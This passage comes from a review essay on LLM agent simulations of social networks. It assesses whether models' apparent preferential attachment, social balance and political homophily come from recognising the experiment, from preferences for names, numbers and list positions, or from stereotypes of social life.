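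In a pilot review of 39 papers, the auditors used earlier models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 and found a rate of 50.8%. They conclude that the problem grows as models become more capable. This is plausible, but the later audit used newer models and also covered many more studies, so part of the increase could come from the choice of studies. Testing the newer models on the original 39 papers would separate the two effects.

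The wording of the test also limits what it can show, because it told the model that it was the subject of a study and so encouraged it to look for signs of one. A model that can name preferential attachment when asked may not have made the connection while choosing friends. Naming it may take little more than careful reading, since a prompt that lists people's popularity and asks whom to befriend nearly describes the phenomenon.

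### The social balance experiments

Better evidence would show that the behaviour changes when recognition becomes harder. The auditors re-ran five published experiments to look for such a change. Their clearest evidence for the recognition view comes from the social balance experiment.

In 1946 the psychologist Fritz Heider published the theory of social balance, in which a friend's friend is a friend, a friend's enemy is an enemy, an enemy's friend is an enemy, and an enemy's enemy is a friend. A group of three is balanced if all are friends, or if two are friends and both are enemies of the third. In a looser version, three mutual enemies are also balanced. If Ann likes both Bob and Carla, but Bob and Carla dislike each other, the group is unbalanced and the theory predicts that someone's attitude will change.

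Cisneros-Velarde (2024), in *Large Language Models can Achieve Social Balance*, tested this with groups of three agents. Each agent had a positive or negative attitude to each of the other two, which makes six attitudes and 64 possible starting patterns. Cisneros-Velarde ran each pattern ten times. In each of ten rounds, every agent updated both of its attitudes.

The prompt for an update consisted of three facts and a question. The facts might be that the agent has a positive opinion of Individual 1, Individual 1 has a negative opinion of Individual 2, and the agent has a positive opinion of Individual 2. The question was whether the agent's new opinion of Individual 1 would be negative or positive, and the prompt included a request for an explanation. Some versions used the word "relationship" or "appraisal" instead of "opinion". Some also replaced the third fact, the agent's attitude to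 Individual 2, with Individual 2's attitude to the agent.

These are the percentages of runs that ended in balance for two versions of Meta's Llama 3, the larger with 70 billion adjustable numbers and the smaller with 8 billion:

| Wording | Third fact | Larger Llama 3 | Smaller Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relationship | Agent's attitude | 77% | 6% |
| Relationship | Individual 2's attitude | 88% | 26% |
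| Appraisal | Agent's attitude | 100% | 44% |
| Appraisal | Individual 2's attitude | 55% | 0% |
| Opinion | Agent's attitude | 19% | 98% |
| Opinion | Individual 2's attitude | 27% | 56% |

Only 5 of the 64 possible patterns are balanced, so random attitudes would produce balance about 8% of the time. The larger model exceeded this rate in every version, but changing a single word greatly altered its results, and altered the smaller model's in a different way. Heider's theory applies equally to opinions, appraisals and relationships, so a model that recognised the theory and followed it should have reached balance under all three wordings.

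The auditors considered the prompt a giveaway, and all six of their recent models identified the theory behind it. They therefore made several changes:

- Each agent received a name and a personality.
- Agents no longer learned directly who liked whom. They talked to one another and had to infer it from the conversation.
- The prompt no longer asked for a positive or negative answer. Agents wrote a new description of their opinion of the others, and a program that rates the emotional tone of text classed each description as positive or negative.

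The auditors used the larger Llama 3 with the same 64 starting patterns and ten runs of each. The proportion of balanced groups fell from 60.7% to 34.4%. They conclude that the models tend toward balance only when the prompt supplies the theory.

The comparison is weaker than it looks because the starting figure of 60.73% equals the average of the larger model's six results in Cisneros-Velarde's experiment, which mixes all three wordings. The re-run asked agents about their opinions, and the original prompt that the auditors print also uses the word "opinion". With that wording, Cisneros-Velarde had found balance in only 19% or 27% of runs. Compared with those figures, hiding the theory was associated with an increase in balance rather than a decrease.

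The changes also did more than hide the theory. When the auditors introduced them in stages, conversation alone made almost no difference. The proportion of balanced groups fell by 14 percentage points with personalities and by 26 with the measures against recognition. The total drop was also 26 points, which suggests that these figures are cumulative. If so, personalities account for 14 points of the drop and concealment for 12.

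Concealment removed information that people would use. People may feel pressure to choose between two friends who hate each other, but only if they know about the quarrel. A fall in balance could therefore mean that the agents failed to work out who disliked whom. A fairer test would be to ask each agent what it believed about the others' attitudes, then check whether its own attitudes were balanced given those beliefs.

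According to the auditors' description of the conversations, agents who had befriended two enemies typically remarked on the imbalance but kept both friendships, contrary to Heider's rule. These agents were also friendlier in general, which might explain why a third of the groups were still balanced. If each of the six attitudes were positive 84% of the time, independently of the rest, about 35% of groups would consist entirely of friends even without any tendency towards balance.

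The two accounts of the original prompt also disagree. According to *The PIMMUR Principles*, agents often mentioned Heider's theory in their reasoning when the prompt made the purpose obvious. Cisneros-Velarde searched 230,400 explanations from the larger Llama 3 and found the phrase "social balance" in three. The word "dissonance", which psychologists use for the discomfort of holding conflicting attitudes, appeared in 13.8% of explanations in the version that always produced balance. It never appeared in the "relationship" versions, where the model still reached balance in about 80% of runs. These explanations give little evidence that the model used the theory, though it could have done so without naming it.

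### The other four re-runs

Two of the remaining re-runs were more a test of whether models follow instructions than of whether they recognise the experiment. In a simulation of fake news, the original prompt had told agents to show confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits one's existing beliefs. Removing that instruction reduced the final share of believers from 56% to 33%. In a version of the telephone game, where each agent passes a message to the next, removing an instruction to be as accurate as possible made messages drift faster from the original. In the third re-run, agents had to learn other agents' answers to a question through conversation instead of seeing them in a list, and they gave up their own answer less often. Here too, the change made the experiment's purpose less obvious, but it also made the information harder to obtain.

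The re-run most relevant to network formation, however, reproduced the original pattern. The auditors repeated De Marzo and colleagues' simulation of a growing network with 300 members, but hid how many links each member had. Each newcomer instead chatted with every existing member, wrote a one-sentence impression of each, and used those impressions to choose three friends. A few members still collected a large share of the links, and the distribution of links was statistically indistinguishable from the original.

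This is evidence against the idea that the lopsided pattern depends on a prompt that reveals the theory. It does not show that the models tend to follow popularity, because popularity was no longer visible. The pattern may have arisen because some members made a good impression on everyone.

### The dispute over naming conventions

The most detailed argument about recognition concerns a task in which agents have to agree on a name. Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, later published in *Science Advances*, created groups of 24 agents, all running on the same model. A program repeatedly picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Agents could see the results of their last five games but were not told in the prompt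 that they belonged to a group or that their partners changed.

With all four models tested, the whole group eventually settled on one letter, as groups of people had in earlier experiments. Some letters were more likely to win than others, even when single agents had no initial preference. Between Q and M, for example, agents chose each about half the time in their first game, but groups were more likely to settle on M. Flint Ashery and colleagues call this collective bias. They also added agents that always used the losing letter, and enough of these could convert the rest of the group. The share needed ranged from 2% to 67% of the group, depending on the model and the letter.

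Barrie and Törnberg objected that the simulation's code narrows an agent's options to the last matching word, which makes later matches more likely whatever the model does. Their second objection was data leakage. They showed the game's rules to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory, what the best move after a match would be, and how the game would end. Most models identified a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice, and recommended repeating a successful move. Fewer correctly predicted that play would settle on a single choice. Barrie and Törnberg concluded that the agents might be behaving as people do or reproducing what they know about such games, and that the results look the same either way.

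The reply came in Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli's *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025). They defended the narrowing rule as a standard part of the naming game, and pointed out that it acts within pairs and treats all letters alike. It therefore cannot explain why different pairs come to agree, or why one letter wins more often than another. On data leakage, they made several points:

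- Asked whether they were playing against one player or a whole population, all the models said one player. Most research on naming games concerns large groups, so the models had apparently not recognised this experiment.
- A pair that stuck permanently to its first successful letter would prevent wider agreement, because other pairs would have settled on other letters.
- Published research does not say which letter should win, so it cannot explain collective bias.
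- Groups changed their letter under pressure from a minority. Some groups using Llama 3.1 even abandoned an established letter without any such pressure, although the textbook advice is to keep a successful convention.
- A model can recognise a game and still base its choice only on the instructions in the prompt.

Collective bias is the strongest of these points. No human habit or published theory favours M over Q, so something else must have produced that preference.

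The points about group agreement are less decisive because a simple rule followed by each player could produce that agreement. In the Q and M test, agents that had played one game repeated a successful letter 99.4% of the time and switched after a mismatch 97.3% of the time. When agents switch after a mismatch, pairs do not stay locked into different letters, and a persistent minority can win the others over. A model could have learned this rule from game theory, from accounts of people trying to coordinate, or from the prompt, where it is told that matching earns points. The agreement would then be a product of the group, as Flint Ashery and colleagues maintain, but we still would not know where each agent's rule came from.

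Flint Ashery and colleagues accept that recognition can matter in other experiments. They chose a coordination game partly because it has no single correct answer to remember. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other can reject the offer. When models played it in informal tests in early 2024, most generated explanations that their choices were based on the existing literature.

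### Separating knowledge of a theory from the habit it describes

Orne's early experiment linked each participant's guess about the hypothesis to that participant's behaviour. Most of the evidence on language models lacks this link. The PIMMUR auditors measured whether models from 2026 recognised the experiments, but they re-ran the experiments on social balance, fake news, the telephone game and peer influence with the older Llama 3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o Mini. They did not show that a model was more likely to produce the expected result when it had recognised the experiment.

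A sociologist can lecture on homophily and still have a varied circle of friends, but a language model gets both its knowledge and its habits from text. People can also pick up behaviour from a description of it. Barrie and Törnberg cite a study in which economics students were more likely than others to behave as economic theory predicts.

A model that learned from textbooks to befriend friends of friends, and did so in every kind of task, would have internalised a social heuristic, even if the textbooks were its only source. On the recognition view, the behaviour would not persist if the model did not connect the task with research. A test can therefore distinguish recognition from an internalised heuristic by changing whether the model makes that connection, while keeping the social situation the same, and comparing its behaviour.

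One such test would mislead the model about the expected result. The prompt could describe the same candidates and contacts each time, but say in one version that the researchers expect newcomers to seek out popular members and in another that they expect newcomers to avoid them. If the model's choices followed the stated expectation, this would suggest that it was behaving like Orne's good subject. Unchanged choices would count against that explanation, though the model might still be recalling the published result and ignoring the expectation in the prompt. Barrie and Törnberg suggest using a newly invented game, which would have no published result to recall. They point out that researchers would then also need to know how people behave in the game.

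Researchers could also examine a model's internal activity. Barrie and Törnberg mention sparse autoencoders, which break this activity into more interpretable parts. If some part became active whenever a model recognised a social experiment, researchers could suppress it and see whether the model's choices changed. That would test whether recognition caused the behaviour, which researchers cannot test by asking the model.

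*The PIMMUR Principles* proposes testing models trained only on historical text, such as Talkie-13B and Ranke-4B, because that text should contain no descriptions of experiments devised later. The auditors have not run this test. If a language model trained on nothing written after 1930 still favoured popular members, it could not be recalling the mathematical model of preferential attachment that De Marzo and colleagues build on, which dates from 1999. However, its training text would include many older remarks about people flocking to the popular, and the saying that the enemy of my enemy is my friend is much older than Heider's balance theory.

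## The view that models respond to numbers, names and prompt layout

The explanations so far assume that a model treats the prompt as a description of people. A model might instead choose a candidate because of a large number, a favoured string of letters or a position in the list. The resulting network could look like a human one even if the model used no knowledge of social life.

### Four networks grown by GPT-3.5

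De Marzo and colleagues reported the first clear evidence for this view in December 2023. Their results are now mainly of historical interest because they used GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT, but later researchers still have to deal with the problem they found.

Their prompt told the model that it had entered a virtual social network and had to connect to a fixed number of people from a list. The list showed every member with a random three-character name and a current number of connections. The researchers shuffled the list at every step so that no member could benefit from its position.

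They then varied two things. The list either showed or hid the numbers of connections. And members either kept their names throughout, or a program redistributed the names among them before each choice while keeping track of who was who. This gave four kinds of network:

| | Names fixed | Names reshuffled |
|---|---|---|
| Connections shown | Hub and spokes: a handful of members have nearly all the links | A few very popular members, mostly early arrivals |
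| Connections hidden | A few very popular members, who may have arrived at any time | A random network with no very popular members |

When connections were hidden and names were fixed, some members became very popular. This is surprising because the model could not see who was popular, so one would expect it to spread its links fairly evenly. The network also looked more like a real online network than the one grown with connections shown.

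De Marzo and colleagues attribute this to a token prior, a preference for some strings over others. Suppose GPT-3.5 favors the string "kai". The same preference applies to every choice, even with no memory of earlier ones, so links accumulate on the member with that name. A member's total then depends on how strongly the model favors its name and how long it has been on the list. If the model favors a few strings much more than the rest, the members with those names become hubs.

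The members' ages support this explanation. Under preferential attachment, older members tend to have more links because they start gaining them earlier, and those links attract more. In the network with hidden connections and fixed names, members' ages were unrelated to how many links they had, because a member who joined late could still gain the most links if its name was attractive.

Reshuffling gives the favoured string to a different member each time, so the model's preference remains but the advantage averages out. When connections were hidden, nothing else distinguished the members, and the network came out random. Popular members emerged again when connections were shown. Their names and places in the list kept changing, so the model could only have picked them out by their connection counts. De Marzo and colleagues conclude that the hub-and-spoke network came from the model favouring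 both certain names and high connection counts.

The researchers fitted a power law with an exponent of 1.93 (± 0.12) to the network with connections shown and names reshuffled. This exponent describes the finished network, whereas μ describes the linking rule. With this exponent, members with twice as many links are about a quarter as common (2^−1.93 ≈ 0.26), which is close to the pattern on Twitter. The researchers also estimated the linking rule by comparing snapshots of the growing network to see which members had gained links, and found that it was approximately linear.

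These two results don't fit together perfectly. In its standard form, the linear rule gives an exponent of 3 in a large network, which would make members with twice as many links only an eighth as common. An exponent near 2 means that links were more concentrated than that. An exponent below 2 could not last as the network grew, because the average number of links would have to keep rising, and each newcomer adds only a fixed number. The networks had at most about 2,500 members, and De Marzo and colleagues note that cost kept them from growing larger ones. GPT-3.5 clearly favoured members with more links, but the evidence that it did so in the same proportion as people is weaker.

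### Picking the largest number

Mehdizadeh and Hilbert ran a version of their task that listed only members' names and connection counts. Newcomers saw 10 or 50 members and made two or five links. They compared the resulting networks with simulations of several fixed rules, including preferential attachment and highest-degree attachment. Gemini's networks resembled the highest-degree simulations, especially when newcomers saw 50 members, and the other three models behaved similarly. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert suggest that the models may be motivated to connect to the most popular members, or may "simply orient themselves on the only thing they were given".

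The list contained only meaningless names and the counts, so the counts were the only meaningful information a model could use to choose. A program that picks the largest numbers would make the same choices, and it would do the same with a list of prices or temperatures. This condition therefore cannot distinguish a preference for popular people from a preference for large numbers.

Papachristou and Yuan found that the format of the information also matters. In their main test of preferential attachment, the prompt listed the names of each member's contacts. In a variant, it gave only the number of contacts. Both versions show who is popular, since the names can be counted. But when given only the numbers, every model produced star-like networks at every temperature, even GPT-3.5, which had come closest to the human pattern when given the names. If the models were simply selecting popular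 members, the format should have made less difference.

The experimenter's choice of which candidates to show the model also shapes the network. In Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's networks of 1,500 members, a founding member would appear on only about 217 of the lists of 50, or 57 of the lists of 10, so even a model that always picked the candidate with the largest number could not have given one member all the links. *Emergence of Preferential Attachment and Glass-Ceiling Effects in Autonomous Networks of LLMs* describes a 2026 experiment in which a program chooses the candidates with probabilities that depend on their prominence. If prominent candidates appear more often, they will gain more links even from a model that chooses at random.

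The evidence does not establish that models moved from a roughly linear rule in 2023 to picking the maximum in 2025, because Mehdizadeh and Hilbert did not reshuffle names, and GPT-3.5 also produced extreme hubs when names stayed fixed. Names may have had some extra influence in Mehdizadeh and Hilbert's experiment because the models sometimes answered with a name that was not on the list. If asking again did not help, the program substituted the member with the most similar name. Repeating the degree-only condition with reshuffled names would show how much of the concentration comes from the counts.

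### Preferences among equally good options

Newer models still have strong preferences among equally good options. Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, asked models for a random whole number and calculated the exact probability of each answer instead of sampling answers. In all 15 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version, the tuned model spread its probability less evenly. The base version of Google's Gemma 3 4B came fairly close to an even spread when picking a number from 1 to 30. The tuned version, whose reply was made to begin with "Answer:", picked 17 almost every time. Tuned models also avoided round numbers and the ends of the range, but they had no common favourite in ranges larger than 1 to 10.

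De Marzo and colleagues suggested that token priors come from the frequency of letters and numbers in the training text. Ansari's results suggest this is not the full explanation, at least for numbers. A preference that came directly from the training text should be strong in base models too, but the base models chose more evenly.

Such preferences can also change with the question. *When Every Choice Is Correct* (Huang and Liu, 2026) reports that when valid answers ranged from 1 to 30, the small model Qwen3-4B gave 17 about 79% of the probability it assigned to them. When the range was 1 to 40, only 2% of its sampled replies were 17, but switching off a single unit inside the model raised this to 77%. A researcher therefore cannot measure a model's name preferences once and correct for them in every later experiment.

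Other labels have similar effects. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), models had to choose between options labelled with Greek letters. GPT 5.1 favoured β, while Qwen 3.6 Plus chose α 40% of the time. Models in these tests have almost no other basis for choosing, much like when De Marzo and colleagues hid the connections. A label should matter less when the prompt gives a better reason to choose.

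The order of a list can also affect what models choose. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) gave models identical descriptions of two tools, and the first tool's share of the choices was about 72 percentage points higher than the second's, though Claude favoured the second. With 160 candidates, most models in *Overwhelmed by Choice* (2026) picked mainly from the early part of the list, even when the index numbers were reversed, so the cause was position rather than numbering. But in *MORABLES* (2025), a test in which models choose the moral of a fable, GPT-4o showed little or no such bias, and Llama 3.3 tended to favour the second option.

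*Not Birds of a Feather* (2026), an experiment on how agents choose partners, randomises the names and order of the candidates in every trial so that neither a name nor a position repeatedly favours the same candidate. Randomising does not make the model consider the whole list, though. If a model mostly picks from the first ten of 50 candidates, it behaves as if the experimenter had shown it a much smaller sample.

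### Popularity counts in a shuffled list

The best recent test of whether models respond to numbers is *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026), which had 13 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, recommend songs. Each agent saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, picked four, read their lyrics and decided which to recommend. For each model, one group of agents chose without seeing anyone else's recommendations. Eight other groups saw how many recommendations each song had received so far, with the titles in random order. Another eight also saw the counts, but with the songs listed from most to least recommended.

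Showing the counts changed what agents recommended in all 13 models, even when the titles were in random order. Sorting the list by popularity strengthened the effect in 12 of them. When agents saw no counts, most models picked about equally from all parts of the list, so position had little effect when the list was shuffled.

A preference for certain titles cannot explain the result either, because it would have produced the same favourites in every group. Without counts, two random halves of a model's agents gave nearly the same share of recommendations to each song. With counts, groups of agents from the same model developed clearly different favourites from the same songs. An early recommendation or two gave a song a higher count, which attracted later agents.

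Numbers therefore influence current models even without cues from names or order. The experiment doesn't show why: an agent may have followed the count to match what others liked, or because one number was larger than the rest. DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, mentioned the songs' popularity in every record of its reasoning, so it at least interpreted the numbers as popularity. This slightly favours the social explanation, but written reasoning may not show what caused a choice.

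### The same fifty people, linked in four ways

Prompt layout affects homophily as well as popularity. Kilaru, Manikyala and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLMs Generate Realistic Social Networks?*, created profiles of 50 fictional people and used them unchanged throughout. Each profile gave a person's gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion, political affiliation and interests. Three sizes of GPT-4.1 then linked these people as friends by four methods:

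- **Sequential:** the model takes one person at a time, sees the other 49 profiles and names that person's friends.
- **Local:** the model does the same but sees only 12 other people.
- **Iterative:** the model starts from the sequential network and revises it over three rounds.
- **Global:** the model sees all 50 profiles together and produces the whole network in one answer.

The researchers also varied the country in the prompt (the United States, India, Japan or Brazil) and the language (English, Spanish, Hindi or Japanese). They ran each combination they tested twice, which produced 192 networks. They measured homophily by dividing the actual share of same-group links by the share expected by chance, so a ratio of 1 means no homophily.

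Political affiliation usually had the highest ratio under the sequential, local and iterative methods. Under the global method, age usually did, with an average ratio of 1.82 against 1.61 for politics. The people and the task of deciding who was friends with whom were the same, so a stable set of social preferences should have given similar results. Kilaru and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that ages are easy to spot in a long list, while political similarity stands out more when the model considers one person at a time.

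The ratios don't show that age divided the global networks more than politics did. With 26 Republicans and 24 Democrats, chance alone would put 49% of links within a party, so the ratio for politics cannot exceed 2.04. A ratio of 1.61 means that 79% of links stayed within a party. If there were five equal age groups, a ratio of 1.82 would mean that only about a third of links stayed within an age group. Comparing the same attribute across methods is safer, and it does show an effect of layout. The global method had the highest ratio of the four methods for age and the lowest for politics.

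Prompt language affected religious homophily most. With the country fixed as the United States, Hindi prompts increased religious homophily considerably, to a ratio of 1.74 under the global method. Political homophily stayed between 1.57 and 1.79 in every language. Kilaru and colleagues suggest that religion is a more prominent basis of social life in Hindi text.

If so, the result fits absorbed social habits better than the deflationary view, since there is no obvious reason why Hindi words would make religious labels in particular easier to match. But the models also have information about India when prompted in English. When the prompt was in English and only the country changed, political homophily usually varied more than religious homophily. The Hindi effect therefore seems to depend on the language itself, not only on the model's information about a society.

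The sequential networks also show how a simple process can resemble another social habit, befriending friends of friends. Their clustering coefficient, which measures how often a person's friends are also friends with each other, was 0.61 for the middle-sized model, compared with 0.45 in real networks and 0.19 in random networks with as many links as the real ones. Kilaru and colleagues infer that language models have internalised a tendency towards socially balanced groups. But in the sequential method, the model never sees anyone else's links, so it cannot deliberately choose a friend of a friend. If it links people with similar profiles, those people will often be linked to each other and to the same third parties, forming triangles even if the model has no preference for triangles.

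### Replies to the deflationary view

One reply to this view is that attributes drew the models away from the members with the most connections. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert use this result to argue that name preferences had little influence on homophily, since the coefficient for political orientation was above 0.95. They are right about names, because the names were unrelated to politics. A preference for certain names would have drawn liberals and conservatives to the same members and lowered the coefficient. Always picking the largest number would also have given a coefficient near zero.

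The reply is weaker where homophily was weak. A model that ignored gender and picked the largest numbers would be expected to have a near-zero coefficient for gender, as Llama did. Strong homophily could also come from another simple process, in which the model looks for lines that repeat a word from its own profile. The links between active and passive members are evidence against word matching as a general rule, but word matching could still explain the results for politics.

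A second reply is that lucky numbers had only a weak effect, which suggests that models do not respond to just any number in a prompt. But the lucky-number task tested a different preference from the network task, for matching numbers rather than larger ones. The weak effect can also be explained without social knowledge, since two members rarely shared a lucky number.

The reshuffling experiment is the strongest evidence against this view. GPT-3.5 still favoured members with many connections when neither their names nor their positions could have helped them. It also did not always pick the member with the most connections, which would have produced a hub-and-spoke network. Names and order therefore cannot be the whole explanation, but numbers still could be. The full list eventually contained more than a thousand members, and a model that searches such a list imperfectly will often miss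 the largest number and pick another large one. This would produce a graded preference for high counts even if the model were not responding to popularity.

In all these experiments on popularity, the larger number also meant more friends or more recommendations. To separate the two, an experiment would have to keep the numbers the same and change what they count, for example by describing them as complaints against each member. A model that responds to large numbers would make the same choices, while one that responds to popularity would not.

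## The view that models repeat a stereotype of social life

People write about social life selectively. They may describe a family quarrel over politics in a post or newspaper column, but they rarely write about the many dinners where relatives of different parties talk about the weather. They also generalise, complaining that liberals and conservatives no longer mix but rarely saying how often they do. A language model trained on this writing would learn how people describe social life, which may differ a lot from how they live. On this view, a model that plays a Republican and befriends only Republicans is following the way people write about Republicans.

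The stereotype view differs from the view that models absorbed habits because it relies on commentary about behaviour rather than the traces that behaviour leaves in text. It also differs from the recognition view, because a stereotype could influence any task that mentions a group, even one that does not resemble an experiment.

### Three predictions

The first prediction is that a model that follows common beliefs about social life should usually deviate from chance in the same direction as people. Many of these beliefs have some basis, since friends do tend to share their politics and people do go along with those around them.

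A model should also exaggerate the divisions that people discuss constantly, and it may understate those that people seldom mention. This is because how often writers mention a pattern depends on how striking or controversial it is, and only loosely on how strong it is.

The third is that agents with the same label should vary less than real members of the group do, because the same stereotype applies to all of them.

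Errors of size and variety can also arise when a model has learned nothing false. Suppose people choose a contact from their own party 70% of the time. A model that has learned this rate exactly, but always gives the most likely answer, will choose a same-party contact 100% of the time. Unlike a stereotype, however, which would exaggerate only some majority tendencies, always giving the most likely answer would exaggerate all of them.

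Mühlenbernd (2026), in *Social Meaning in Large Language Models*, measured direction and size separately, using judgements about people instead of choices of contacts. In the human experiment, 371 participants read a dialogue in which a speaker gave an exact or rough number, such as "$500" or "about $500" for the price of a bicycle. The listener was either someone who needed precision, such as an insurance agent, or a friend asking casually. Participants then rated the speaker on traits such as competence and likeability. Their ratings showed ten significant effects. For example, they rated exact speakers as more competent, especially when the listener needed precision.

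GPT-4o Mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all got the direction of all ten effects right. To compare sizes, Mühlenbernd divided each model effect by the human one, so that a ratio of 1 was a perfect match, and averaged the distances from 1. When the models received the same instructions as people, the average distance was 0.39 for GPT, 0.54 for Claude and 1.48 for Gemini. The ratio cannot fall below 0, so Gemini's average distance above 1 means that it exaggerated at least some effects. Prompting the models to consider what the speaker might know and want reduced the distance to 0.31 for Claude and 0.85 for Gemini but hardly changed it for GPT. Some of the exaggeration therefore depends on how a model approaches the question rather than on a fixed belief about people.

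### Political homophily

The main evidence on networks comes from a study that Chang and colleagues posted in 2024 and published in 2025. They created 50 fictional people to match the American population, each with a gender, age, race or ethnicity, religion and political party. Models then linked these people as friends by three methods. In the global method, the model produced the whole network in one answer. In the local method, it played one person at a time and chose friends from the other 49. The sequential method also showed the model each candidate's current friends. Kilaru and colleagues later had models produce a whole network in one answer too, but they used the names "local" and "sequential" for different methods.

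Chang and colleagues compared the results with eight real friendship networks, including networks of physicians, students and prisoners. They measured:

- the share of possible links that existed
- how often a person's friends were friends with each other
- the share of people in the largest connected group
- the typical number of steps between two people
- how sharply the network divided into communities
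- how unequally links were distributed

The global networks were too sparse and fragmented. GPT-3.5's local and sequential networks overlapped with the real ones on the first five measures, and the sequential networks also came close to the real distribution of links, in which a few people have very many friends. On a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap), the sequential networks averaged 0.33 from the real ones. The best of three standard mathematical models averaged 0.50, even after the researchers had fitted it to the real networks.

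But GPT-3.5 was the best match among six models. The other five created far too many friendships, though most produced a realistic number when the researchers told them how many friends each person should choose. The realistic structure therefore depends partly on choosing the right model.

Political homophily was too strong in all six models. Chang and colleagues divided the actual share of cross-party links by the share expected by chance, so lower ratios mean more homophily. GPT-3.5's ratio was 0.18 with the local method and 0.34 with the sequential method, compared with 0.53 in a study of Twitter. If links formed at random, 51% would be cross-party, so GPT-3.5's ratios correspond to about 9% and 17% of links, and the Twitter ratio to 27%. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B created no cross-party friendships, and their networks split into two separate halves.

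Twitter is a lenient standard, because that study sampled people who followed politicians and probably cared more than most about the politics of their contacts. Chang and colleagues also used an isolation index, which is the average share of conservatives among conservatives' contacts minus the average share among liberals' contacts. It was 0.73 for the local networks and 0.53 for the sequential ones. In earlier research on Americans, it was 0.40 on Twitter, 0.30 among people they trusted, 0.24 within families and 0.17 at work. Some of the separation among real contacts may also come from where people live and work, which could not affect the model.

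Political homophily was still by far the strongest when the researchers shuffled the attributes among the 50 people, so the effect does not come from other attributes that go together with party. But the short profiles may have contributed. Homophily by any attribute increased when the model saw only that attribute. Someone who befriends a neighbour from the other party usually knows much more about them than the five facts the model had.

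To enrich the profiles, Chang and colleagues had the model write 8 to 12 words about each person's interests. It gave an interest in "social justice" to 62.5% of Democrats and 0.2% of Republicans, and an interest in "conservative politics" to 41.6% of Republicans and no Democrats. Adding these interests made political homophily slightly stronger. When they gave the model the interests without the demographic facts, homophily weakened for every attribute but remained strongest for party.

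Here the stereotype appears in the model's own writing, before any choice of friends. But the request encouraged it. A person asked to sum up a stranger's interests from five demographic facts would probably generalise too.

Chang and colleagues suggest that the excess arises because online text is highly polarised and because people often discuss polarisation online. Polarised text reflects how people behave online, so a model that learned from it would have absorbed a real habit from an unrepresentative place. Only the discussion of polarisation would teach a stereotype. Researchers could test between these explanations by asking people to guess how many friendships cross party lines. If the models' networks were closer to those guesses than to actual friendships, that would favour the stereotype explanation. Chang and colleagues did not collect such guesses.

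*Validating LLM-generated political networks with survey-reported partisan exposure* (Tonin, Tizzoni and colleagues, 2026) made a closer comparison by using real people's profiles. The researchers took 100 respondents from an American election survey who had rated how many of their friends and family were Democrats and how many were Republicans, from 1 (none) to 5 (all). They gave five models the respondents' demographic details and 2020 vote, and had the models choose each respondent's friends from among the others. They generated 1,000 networks, converted each person's shares of Democratic and Republican friends to the same five-point scale, and compared them with that person's survey answers.

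Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen2.5 72B separated the parties more than the respondents reported. Llama 3.1 70B deviated most, overstating friends from the person's own party and understating friends from the other party, each by more than one point. Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B instead mostly gave people too few Republican friends, even when the person was a Republican. A stereotype of a divided country would not lead to that error, but a general preference for profiles of Democrats might.

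The conversion probably inflates the separation. Tonin and colleagues coded any share up to 20% as 1 and any share above 80% as 5, but a respondent with a few Republican friends would be unlikely to answer "none of them". The survey question also covered family, whom people mostly don't choose. Neither problem is likely to explain all of the largest deviations, because the coding should shift an answer by only about one point.

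Tonin and colleagues also compared pairs of networks from the same model whose political assortativity differed by less than 0.02. The same person's exposure to a party could still differ by about a full point, on average, between the two networks. A model can therefore match the overall level of homophily and still connect individuals to the wrong people.

### Race, religion and opinions

Models do not exaggerate homophily for every attribute. The table compares GPT-3.5's sequential networks with figures that Chang and colleagues collected from earlier research. The survey column shows whom Americans confided in, according to the 2004 General Social Survey. Lower ratios again mean more homophily.

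| Attribute | GPT-3.5 | Survey of confidants | Social media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 0.34 | – | 0.53 (Twitter) |
| Gender | 0.78 | 0.88 | 1.04 (MySpace) |
| Race or ethnicity | 0.80 | 0.25 | 0.44 (MySpace) |
| Religion | 0.81 | 0.44 | 0.69 (MySpace) |
| Age | 0.90 | 0.60 | – |

Ties between people of different races were 75% rarer than chance would predict among real confidants, but only 20% rarer in the model's networks. The model also understated the divide between religions, though by less. Race divides Americans' friendships more than religion, age or gender does, but the model ranked these attributes differently.

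A model that always gave the most likely answer should have exaggerated the role of race and religion too, so this result is evidence that the mechanism is not the full explanation. The stereotype view could still explain the result if people write less about racial separation among friends than about political separation, but nobody has measured whether they do. Chang and colleagues suggest another possible cause, that developers trained the models not to let sensitive attributes such as race influence their answers.

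The opportunity to meet complicates the racial comparison more than the political one, because Americans of different races often live in different neighbourhoods and attend different churches. The model's weak racial homophily might be close to what people would choose if they met everyone equally often. Allowing for opportunity could therefore remove the model's shortfall in racial homophily, although it increases the model's excess in political homophily.

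Models also separate people less than expected when they see opinions instead of party labels. Proma, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?*, repeated an experiment on political opinions with 12 models. In the original, people rated a political statement from 0 (strongly disagree) to 4 (strongly agree), saw other participants' ratings and reasons, could revise their own rating, and then chose whom to follow. Each model played 341 of the original participants, using their demographic details and personality test scores. Each participant had completed three rounds on immigration or on oil and fuel.

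The researchers measured conformity as the correlation between how far the others' average was from a participant's first rating and how far the participant then moved. The correlation was about 0.32 for people. Eleven of the 12 models scored higher, between 0.34 and 0.55, and the difference was statistically significant for eight of them. The remaining model, Qwen3 4B, showed no conformity.

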